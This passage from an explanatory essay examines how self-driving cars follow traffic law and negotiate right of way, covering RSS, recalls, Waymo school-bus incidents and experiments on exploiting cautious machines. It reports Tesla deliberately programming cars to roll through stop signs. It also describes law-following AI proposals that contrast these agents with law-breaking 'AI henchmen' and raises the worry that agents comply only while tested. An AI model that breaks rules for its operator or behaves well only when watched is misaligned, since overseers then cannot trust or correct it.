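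Rule 129 of the British Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. A British rulebook could include this exception in its rule about the line, so that passing the truck would not count as a violation. The designer would still have to decide when passing is necessary and how far ahead the road must be clear. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set the priorities between rules after public discussion.

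A ranking can also serve the company better than it serves other people. In another of their examples, a car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming car. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others, so the car stays in its lane. That choice seems reasonable, but a car with the same ranking would also accept a serious crash caused by another driver to avoid a minor scrape that would be its own fault, whereas a considerate driver would accept the scrape.

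### How much room to leave

Censi and colleagues took the distinction between causing a crash and merely being in one from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof that a car drives safely, since counting crashes would take too long. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

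RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way rather than take it, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the car behind must keep this distance:

safe distance = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2m) − u² / (2M)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at a rate of up to M while the car behind accelerates at a for its response time, t, and then brakes at a rate of at least m. The first three terms are how far the car behind travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

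Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, m is 4 and M is 8. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, a gap of two seconds. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it would be 73 metres.

If the gap becomes too short, the car behind may not accelerate faster than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *m* or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *M*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that this rule prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

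The proof depends on the values chosen for these quantities. If a designer assumed that the car in front could stop dead, the car behind would need a gap of 65 metres in the example, which would be safer but might hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else.

The principle that right of way is given, not taken, applies even when another road user wrongly goes first. Suppose a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. A car approaching on the crossing road must stop if it has room, even though its light is green, because having priority doesn't permit it to hit anyone. A car must also brake for a pedestrian who steps into the road against a red signal, if it has room to do so.

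RSS makes less difference on the narrow road. It requires two cars that meet head-on to brake in time to avoid a crash. Once they have stopped, it allows either car to back away but doesn't require it, so they still need something like the slope rule.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and notes that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. A company can therefore prove that its car follows the chosen definition of aggressive driving, but not that the definition matches what people on a given street consider reasonable.

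### Agents that read the law

Formulas, rulebooks and RSS all require somebody to translate the law in advance. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, think advanced AI agents could skip this step, because language models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. Their proposal is not about cars but about agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, especially in government. They want these agents to serve the people who employ them but refuse to break the law for them.

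O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employers and break the law whenever doing so serves the employer and the risk seems worth taking. A henchman resembles Holmes's bad man, while a law-following agent is more like the driver who waits at a yield sign when nobody is watching. They would give agents legal duties without legal rights. For the most sensitive jobs, they would also require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may use it.

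The oldest objection to building obedience to traffic law into software is that the law is too vague. O'Keefe and colleagues cite several scholars who argued that legal rules need creative interpretation, which rigid code cannot provide. A language model is less rigid, but it can still reach an eccentric reading of the law and act on it. To avoid this, the agent could predict how a court would rule, assuming no bribed judges or hidden evidence, and act accordingly. That would work poorly for many everyday driving decisions, because courts rarely decide questions such as whether a driver needed to pass a truck.

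Another objection is that legal systems expect some disobedience. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the argument that lawmakers often adopt a simple rule without expecting full enforcement, and a related one that law develops partly because people break it. They agree that an agent should probably sometimes be free to do what it thinks may be illegal. They also consider some laws, such as those against murder, far more important to obey than others, such as those against jaywalking. Somebody would have to decide how important it is to obey each traffic rule, and drivers' informal rules already differ from the traffic code in many places.

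Obedience is also difficult to verify. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers the legal part of the proposal workable but doubts that training can make obedience last, since an agent may comply only during tests. The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars met to discuss it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions but does not present them as a consensus.

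The language models in Yang and colleagues' crossing game were too slow to play against people live, so even a reliable law-reading agent could not drive a car directly. The car would need the results of the agent's reasoning in its driving policy before it set off.

### A rolling stop and a school bus

Tesla deliberately programmed some of its cars to break a traffic law that human drivers often break. From October 2020, some cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which drives under a person's supervision, could roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla described the feature in recall report 22V-037, filed in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. A car could do this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the car was travelling at less than 5.6 mph, it had a good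 view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

These conditions are stricter than those many human drivers set themselves. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the rolling-stop feature, but after meetings with NHTSA it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

Requiring a full stop has a good safety rationale, because a car that has failed to detect a cyclist will treat the junction as empty, and stopping gives it more time to detect them. The recall also shows why it is hard to build tolerated violations into a machine. A police officer can ignore one driver who rolls through an empty junction without approving the violation. But Tesla had written the violation into its software, so a regulator that ignored it would in effect have approved it for tens of thousands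 of cars.

Waymo, by contrast, meant its cars to obey the law that requires American drivers to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began an investigation after reports that they did not. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that a defect could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. In one case in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

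Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, and on 10 December it filed recall 25E084, covering more than 3,000 of them. The violations continued. By late January 2026, Austin's school district had recorded 23 and Atlanta's nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

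On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot penalise anyone, opened its own inquiry. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings about a bus in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

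A temporal-logic rule would not have prevented this. If the rule were "always, if a school bus has active signals, stay behind it until they stop", the car would have taken the answer "No" to mean that the rule didn't apply. A better check might have required the car to confirm the answer with its own cameras before moving, or to wait whenever it was unsure. The car would sometimes wait needlessly behind a parked bus, but that short delay is acceptable because passing a bus with its signals on can kill a child.

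Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a poor model here. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo says its cars are safer than people around school buses. The claim may be true, and none of the incidents they describe involved a collision. But to check it, we would need to know how often Waymos and human drivers each meet a stopped bus and how often they pass one.

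In the latest official step, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. The agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It will examine whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding, so whether the update was inadequate is still unresolved.

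### The careful and competent driver

No car will obey every rule every time, so regulators have to decide what standard is good enough. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make British roads safer overall. The Act also requires a car to be able to drive itself legally, but it allows for some violations by defining this as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

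The phrase is close to one already in British criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company's cars could therefore beat the average crash rate and still drive worse than a careful driver.

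The government asked for evidence on the safety principles between June and September 2025. Its timetable then allowed for small pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026, with the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. The principles will have to explain how to tell whether a car meets the standard. A judge can ask what a careful driver would have done in one case, but testing a car in thousands of simulated conflicts requires a computer model of that driver.

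Waymo (2026) presents a model of this kind, called ReD (for "Reference Driver"), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver predicts what other road users will do and updates its predictions as it observes more. When events depart far enough from those predictions, it brakes, swerves or does both. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents the underlying research, also includes human limits, such as the time people take to gather evidence before they react. It tests the model in three very different kinds of conflict.

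An earlier model, NIEON (Waymo, 2022), represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. It focuses on when that driver would react. ReD can also simulate a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run into the road near her school from behind a double-parked vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

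But the comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school with children about and a double-parked car blocking the view. A car going 15 mph that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the girl. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times. A model that can anticipate danger could help to assess that behaviour, if whoever sets it up makes the simulated driver careful enough.

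Waymo uses ReD to assess its own cars and is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models, so it has an interest in what counts as careful, as Mobileye has with RSS. TU Delft's involvement and publication in the journal *Nature Communications* provide some outside scrutiny of the science, but a regulator would still have to choose how cautious the reference driver should be. The regulator would also need other tests for duties such as stopping for a school bus, because a car can break these without coming close to a collision. Waymo has released ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence, so independent researchers can compare the simulated driver with careful human drivers in traffic conflicts that Waymo did not select.

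## What do people do when a machine always gives way?

Most drivers stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but she can't rely on it, because the next driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. Careful self-driving cars would remove much of that doubt. Adam Millard-Ball, who first made this argument as an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thinks she would then have no reason to wait before crossing.

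### The crosswalk argument

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, models a pedestrian meeting a self-driving car as a game of chicken to work out who yields. An earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians on most streets yield to cars, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision. But a self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and its makers program it to follow the law. If a pedestrian is certain that it will stop, she can step out safely, and waiting only delays her.

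Suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out at once, and thinks being hit would be as bad as losing a year of her life. She should step out only if the chance of being hit is below about one in 3 million. People don't calculate this at the kerb, but the example shows why a small doubt about whether a driver will stop is enough to keep them waiting.

Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and some people to walk or cycle instead. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and self-driving cars might cut in front of one another because the car behind could be relied on to brake. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could give more streets over to pedestrians, which he doesn't regard as a bad outcome. UC Santa Cruz describes his paper as predicting both a shift towards pedestrian-friendly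 neighbourhoods and slower adoption of self-driving cars.

The argument depends on several conditions, some of which Millard-Ball states. The car must have room to stop. At 30 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 18 metres, so it will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead even if it is programmed to yield. It must also detect the pedestrian, and in the crash near the school in Santa Monica, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle.

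The pedestrian also has to know which cars are self-driving. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball expects uncertainty about this to keep people cautious while self-driving cars are still becoming common. If human drivers fail to stop once in 100,000 times and self-driving cars never do, a pedestrian who cannot tell them apart should not step out in front of cars until about 97% of them are self-driving. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise, so she could start taking advantage of them long before that, though she would still have to watch for human drivers in the next lane.

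People can learn such habits without certainty. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome walking calmly into traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because the residents know how local drivers behave. A city's residents could learn how a self-driving fleet behaves in the same way, and more quickly, since all its cars drive alike.

Even if the prediction is right, not all of this behaviour would be exploitation. A pedestrian who no longer waits for cars at a crosswalk where she has priority is only using a right that careless drivers used to deny her. She would be exploiting the cars if she stepped out mid-block, where they have priority.

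It may not be wasteful either. On the narrow road, a car that always swerves for a human driver produces the same total payoff as taking turns would, although its passengers always get the smaller share. At a crosswalk, a pedestrian who saves 10 seconds by delaying one passenger by 8 produces a net gain of 2 seconds. If four more cars with one person each are waiting behind, she still saves 10 seconds, but the five passengers lose 40 in total. A steady stream of pedestrians who each do this could stop traffic, which makes the crossing a social dilemma.

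### Taking the crash out of chicken

Millard-Ball's pedestrian behaves differently because the worst outcome, a collision, is no longer possible. Shirado and colleagues removed that outcome for some of the drivers in their experiment. They recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person steered a robot car about 6.5 centimetres long over the internet, using the view from its camera, and met the same partner in ten rounds. The bonus for each round started at $1.50 and fell with time. A player who collided or took more than 30 seconds earned no bonus for that round. Drivers could leave the road to let the other car pass, but doing so cut their speed by 75%.

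In the manual version, players got a warning when they came close to the other car but had to avoid it themselves. Automatic braking also stopped the car once at a fixed distance, and the player then had to decide what to do. If neither player had moved aside, automatic steering swerved the two cars off the road in opposite directions at the last moment. Another version combined both systems. Both players always had the same system and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which players behaved as described.

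| Automatic system | One player gave way, no messages | Players took turns, no messages | Players took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | About as often as with braking | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each version had only 15 pairs with messages and 15 without, so a few unusual pairs could change the smaller figures. The difference between braking and steering is too large to explain that way.

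Braking seems to have helped by slowing the players down. Shirado and colleagues found that a player who moved aside slowly and from a distance gave the partner time to notice and drive through. With automatic steering, players approached faster, so even if one moved aside a little early, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. In 97% of cases without messages, the players had not moved aside before the warning.

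The payoffs explain much of this. As before, b = 10 and c = 3, where c is the loss from swerving by hand. Automatic steering replaces the crash with a swerve that leaves each driver with 10 − c*, where c* is the loss from being steered aside.

| | Manual | Steering, c* = 2 | Steering, c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0 each | 8 each | 5 each |
| One goes straight, one swerves | 10 and 7 | 10 and 7 | 10 and 7 |
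| Both swerve by hand | 7 each | 7 each | 7 each |
| They take turns | 8.5 each on average | 8.5 each on average | 8.5 each on average |
| What selfish drivers do if neither can predict the other | Go straight 30% of the time | Always go straight | Go straight 60% of the time |

When c* is 2, going straight is better whatever the other driver does. It gives 8 rather than 7 if the other goes straight, and 10 rather than 7 if the other swerves. Two drivers who both go straight get 8 each, more than the 7 each they would get if both swerved. The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, although Shirado and colleagues call it one, because acting selfishly doesn't leave both drivers worse off. If c* equals c, drivers get the same payoff whether they both go straight or both swerve.

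Going straight leaves the drivers worse off only compared with taking turns, and only if c* is more than half of c. With c* at 2, they each get 8 by going straight and 8.5 by taking turns. If c* were 1, going straight would give them 9 each, so they would do worse by taking turns.

The earnings suggest that the experiment was closer to the second case. Among pairs who could send messages, players with automatic steering earned $0.654 per round and manual players $0.558. Players with automatic steering even earned more than those who had managed to take turns, because they drove faster on the approach, which the simple payoffs don't account for. The steering system therefore ended a courteous habit by making it less necessary. A similar system on a real road could do the same and leave everyone better off, provided the automatic swerve was safe and quick.

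The version with both systems is more worrying. The car braked, slowing by 75%, and then swerved, so being steered aside was worse than moving aside by hand (last column of the table). The game was still chicken, and players stood to gain from taking turns. They gave way about as often as players with braking alone, but even when they could send messages, they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, a sixth of the rate for players with braking alone and messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing the meeting as a shared problem once a machine will solve it for them. Players in this version sent a message 17.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% in the manual version.

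The last column also shows a simpler reason to go straight. When the bad outcome is milder, going straight is a better gamble, so selfish drivers who can't predict each other do it 60% of the time instead of 30%.

The effect of automatic steering lasted after it was turned off. In an extra version, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then drove by hand for another five. They knew about the change, but they did not give way significantly more often afterwards. Players who drove by hand first adapted to automatic steering at once. Fifteen pairs are too few to show that nothing changed, and five rounds may be too short to establish a new habit, but drivers in a city that had relied on such systems might need time to start giving way again.

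Shirado and colleagues also report that automatic steering made people selfish. They calculated each player's social value orientation from how the cars moved, and the share of purely self-interested rounds rose from 13.6% to 79.3%. Much of this rise follows from their method, which didn't count an automatic swerve as a benefit to the other player. A player who left the swerving to the machine would score as selfish regardless of how he felt about his partner.

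Players were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much money they had earned. They were also happier with their cars when they could send messages. A machine that avoids every conflict could take away some small pleasures of driving among other people, such as the thank-you wave.

### Less guilt about machines

These players were still dealing with other people. A driver who meets an empty robotaxi may also care less about what happens to it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which 1,975 people played a game once with either an anonymous person or an artificial agent. The experimenters wanted to know why people might cooperate less with machines. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

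In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or keep 100 for herself and leave the first player with nothing. The artificial agent cooperated as often as people had in the same role. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them, and about as many, 83%, expected the machine to. When the partner trusted them, 75% shared the points with a person but only 34% with a machine. A point was worth 2 cents, so those who took everything gained an extra 60 cents.

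The researchers also tested the game of chicken, in which 69% of people cooperated with a person and 56% with a machine. In their version, the pair did best when both players yielded, whereas if both drivers yield on the narrow road, neither uses it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new descriptions of the machine, the effect was weaker in chicken but persisted in the trust game. They think the pandemic may have made people more cautious between the two experiments.

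Another experiment used the stag hunt to test whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. In this game, a player who fails to cooperate with a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than she would have by cooperating. Of the participants, 86% cooperated with a person and 80% with a machine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People took advantage of the machine mainly when they gained from it.

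In the last experiment, the partner first took a risk purely to be kind, and the player could then return the kindness or take everything. 43% of players returned it to a human partner, compared with 22% to a machine. Players who took everything also felt significantly less guilty toward a machine. Each percentage comes from only about 50 people, but the results are consistent with the trust game. In LMU's press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, senior researcher Ophelia Deroy warns that self-driving cars will cause jams of their own if people refuse to let them in.

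Taking points from a machine does no obvious harm because it has no use for them, but delaying a robotaxi also delays any passengers. In one set of repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the machine's earnings went to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study at Universitat Jaume I in Spain, the machine played prisoner's dilemmas for a real person who received its earnings, and people still cooperated less with it. A passenger may therefore give a robotaxi less protection than a human driver would, although a passenger is visible, while the person who received the machine's earnings was an abstraction.

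The effect also seems to depend on where people live (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). Karpus, Shirai and colleagues gave 600 people in Japan the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the American participants from 2021.

| Share who cooperated | United States, with a person | United States, with a machine | Japan, with a person | Japan, with a machine |
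|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Neither difference between how Japanese participants treated people and machines was statistically significant. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it observed, so it does not show that Japanese people treat the two exactly alike. The evidence is better that they exploit machines less than Americans do, at least in the trust game. Japanese participants who had exploited a machine also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

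The researchers think that guilt may restrain people in Japan, though they found only a correlation, and suggest that driverless taxis could be adopted in Tokyo before New York. Games for small sums are weak evidence for a forecast about taxis, but the comparison suggests that people's willingness to exploit machines depends partly on custom. If so, it could change as people get used to machines.

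### A fair car or an altruistic one?

How the machine behaves also matters. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma with one another or with language-model agents. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who evolved reward networks.) Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and partners exchanged messages before choosing. People knew whether their partners were machines.

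The experimenters tested three kinds of agent. Cooperative agents tried to help the human player, selfish agents pursued only their own interest, and fair agents balanced their own interest with the pair's, giving slightly more weight to their own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents almost always cooperated with them.

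People usually promised to cooperate with the cooperative agents too, but then often broke their promises. In surveys after the game, some participants who had met these agents expected others to return the agents' cooperation, while some expected others to exploit it. Those who had met fair agents expected most people to cooperate. What participants expected of others predicted their own behaviour better than anything else in the survey.

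Participants agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with one another, but they also broke those agreements more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

The reason the fair agents were effective is less clear. They sometimes broke promises themselves, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. But this pattern largely reflects the differences between the three characters, so anything else that set the fair agents apart, such as the way they wrote, could explain it. Even if breaking promises occasionally was the cause, designers of self-driving cars should not copy it, because a car that signals that it will wait and then drives off would be dangerous.

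Other experiments show that people can cooperate with machines that keep their word. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept to it, whether the partner was human or artificial. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, report high cooperation with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a repeated game, a player who exploits a partner may face retaliation in the next round. In most traffic encounters nobody can retaliate, but people do meet the same fleet repeatedly. Similarly, participants in the experiment with the three characters met ten partners of the same kind and could learn what to expect.

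A car that is unconditionally kind may therefore bring out less kindness in others than one that shows reasonable concern for its own passengers. Taken literally, the fair character gives the other player's payoff a little under half the weight of its own, which corresponds to an SVO angle of just under 27°. A car needs an angle of only about 21° to accept a 3-second delay that saves a stranger 8 seconds, so a fair car would still let people out of side roads. It would not stop to save someone 5 seconds if that delayed its own passengers by 3, but a car at 45° would.

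A fair car also has to go first when it is its turn, which is difficult for a machine that must never hit anyone. A human driver can keep going and leave others unsure whether she will stop. A self-driving car shouldn't try to frighten people into yielding, and it can't if everyone knows that it will brake.

A self-driving car can still decide what to do once it has stopped. Suppose it is going uphill on the narrow road and meets a driver coming down who ought to back up. An altruistic car reverses, so the driver gets a payoff of 10 and learns to push on next time. A fair car could stay where it is, using the threat of delay to get the driver to back up, as people use the threat of a crash with each other. If a long wait would leave each of them with 5, the driver does better to back up and get 7, as long as he believes that the car will not move first.

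The car's passengers bear half of that delay, and anyone waiting behind is delayed too. A fair car would need to give up after a while, especially if the other driver has a vehicle behind him and cannot reverse. But drivers who discover how long it waits may outwait it. Varying the waiting time would make this less attractive, but it would also make the car harder to predict.

Delay is not much use against pedestrians. Once someone is in front of the car, it has to wait for them to cross, and waiting longer afterwards only holds up its own passengers. A fair car at a busy crosswalk would have to act earlier. It could stop for the people already waiting, then move off slowly while the next person is still several metres from the kerb and can easily see it coming. Where pedestrians have priority and keep arriving without a gap, the car can't take a turn, and a traffic light is a better remedy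 than changing how the car behaves.

### Exploitation or surprise?

There is much less evidence from real streets. Wang, Song and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that human drivers deny self-driving cars the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to one another, but their own experiment didn't involve driving. The paper comparing Japan and America mentions a study in China in which people thought it more acceptable to mistreat self-driving vehicles in traffic than vehicles with human drivers. This finding concerns opinions rather than behaviour, but it agrees with what Americans reported about guilt.

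Questionnaires and video recordings also suggest that pedestrians may take advantage of cautious vehicles once they understand how the vehicles behave. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to compare what people do around self-driving and human-driven cars at the same junctions, because a pedestrian who walks in front of a robotaxi might have walked in front of any slow-moving car.

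*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviews crash reports that Waymo sent to NHTSA for 15 August 2025 to 16 March 2026. It counts 78 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
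| Someone hit a moving Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Only six of the 48 Waymos were yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle when the crash happened, so these crashes don't prove that people can't cope with overcautious cars. Twenty-four were standing at a stop sign or a red light, where any lawful driver would have stopped. Another 13 were moving, four had stopped for passengers, and one was in a line of stopped cars that a speeding vehicle hit. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in this period, so it had a serious crash while yielding less than once in 16 million miles. Without a comparable count for human drivers, we cannot tell whether this is more often than usual.

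Rear-end crashes are also poor evidence that people exploit cautious cars. Someone who exploits such a car relies on it to stop, while a driver who runs into the back of one usually did not expect it to stop or was not looking. More caution could cause both problems, but as people get used to the cars, they should become better at exploiting them and less likely to hit them.

In some of the incidents, the Waymo does seem to have surprised the other road user by braking or stopping. In Phoenix in December, a Waymo braked and changed lanes because of a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Understanding AI suspects that a few other Waymos braked for nothing. One had stopped because it detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. Also in December, a Waymo turning right in Palo Alto stopped partway into a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against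 a red light and rode into its side. The cyclist might have missed the car if it had kept moving.

In the most dramatic case, a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it during the next two minutes or so. Then an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nobody gained or tried to gain anything from the Waymo's caution.

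A driver appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose in only one of the 78 crashes. An SUV cut in front of the car, forced it to stop, and then backed into it twice. The driver gained no time by doing this, so it was hostility rather than exploitation. In three other crashes, a driver turned left across a Waymo's path. Those drivers may have counted on the car to brake, or they may have misjudged the gap, as people do with any car.

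The review could not have found much exploitation in any case, because when someone successfully takes advantage of a cautious car, the car brakes, the other person goes first, and nobody files a crash report. Exploitation would show up instead in the cars' own records of how often people cut in front of them or step out and make them brake hard. Companies hold these records, and counting such incidents per mile in each city over several years would show whether people are learning to take advantage of the cars.

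Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. This is true of the serious crashes it examined. The Waymos that passed stopped school buses made a different kind of mistake, but they caused no injuries, so a review of serious crashes would not include them.

Waymo has reportedly moved towards more assertive driving. If this means that its cars set off promptly on their turn and brake hard only when they have to, other drivers could find them easier to predict. Assertive driving would do less to stop people from exploiting the cars' caution. A more assertive car may persuade an undecided driver to wait, but it must still brake for one who pulls out anyway, and people who regularly use the same streets will eventually notice this. It could also go wrong at crosswalks, where a car that edges forward will mostly deter slow or nervous people,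 while confident commuters walk on.

A software update could help researchers test whether people mainly exploit the cars' caution or are mainly surprised by it. If a company made its cars more assertive in one city and left them unchanged in another, researchers could compare how often people cut in front of the cars, step out in front of them or hit them from behind, before and after the change. If people mainly exploit the caution, they should cut in less at first, then partly return to their old habits as they learn that the cars still stop. If the caution mainly surprised them, rear-end crashes and sudden swerves around the cars should fall and stay down.

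## Can machines settle priority by agreement or payment instead?

A self-driving car has trouble taking its turn with people who know that it will brake. Two self-driving cars, however, can exchange messages before either reaches the junction. They could book a place in it, bid for one or earn points by waiting, and in principle they could read each other's code. These methods don't require a car to give any weight to the other's delay, but they might still provide the benefits of courtesy.

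### Booking a place in the junction

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes replacing traffic lights with an intersection manager, a program that takes bookings from cars to cross.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
2. The manager divides the junction into a grid and works out which squares the car would occupy at each moment.
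3. If no other car has booked those squares for the same moments, the manager confirms the booking and states any conditions. Otherwise it rejects the request or makes a counter-offer.
4. A car without a booking slows down and asks again. It may not enter until it has one.

The manager handles requests in the order they arrive. Like the slope rule, it therefore gives two cars different roles even if they run identical software.

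In a simulated junction with three lanes in each direction, the average delay with bookings reached only about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. A simulated stop sign delayed cars by about 3 seconds more than the minimum even in light traffic, and traffic lights did far worse than bookings at every traffic level tested. Most of this saving comes from precision rather than courtesy, because the cars pass close to one another at speed, which human drivers could not do safely.

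The same precision makes a breakdown more dangerous. A car in the junction has to ignore vehicles that seem about to hit it, because near misses are normal there. Dresner and Stone made one car stop suddenly in a junction with six lanes in each direction, and when the manager did nothing, more than 70 cars crashed. When the manager refused new bookings and broadcast a warning, an average of one or two cars crashed. But this lower figure assumes that the manager learns of the crash immediately.

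Dresner and Stone expect cars to pursue their own interests, so their system does not depend on cars doing favours. For example, a car can send the manager a message when it has left the junction, but this is optional because the car gains nothing by it. But the cars must obey the manager, and a company whose cars entered without a booking would need a reason to stop doing so, such as a penalty.

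Equipping every junction would be expensive. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) therefore proposes a version in which cars agree among themselves on the order in which they cross. According to *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, this brings many of the same benefits where traffic is light or moderate.

### Selling the next turn

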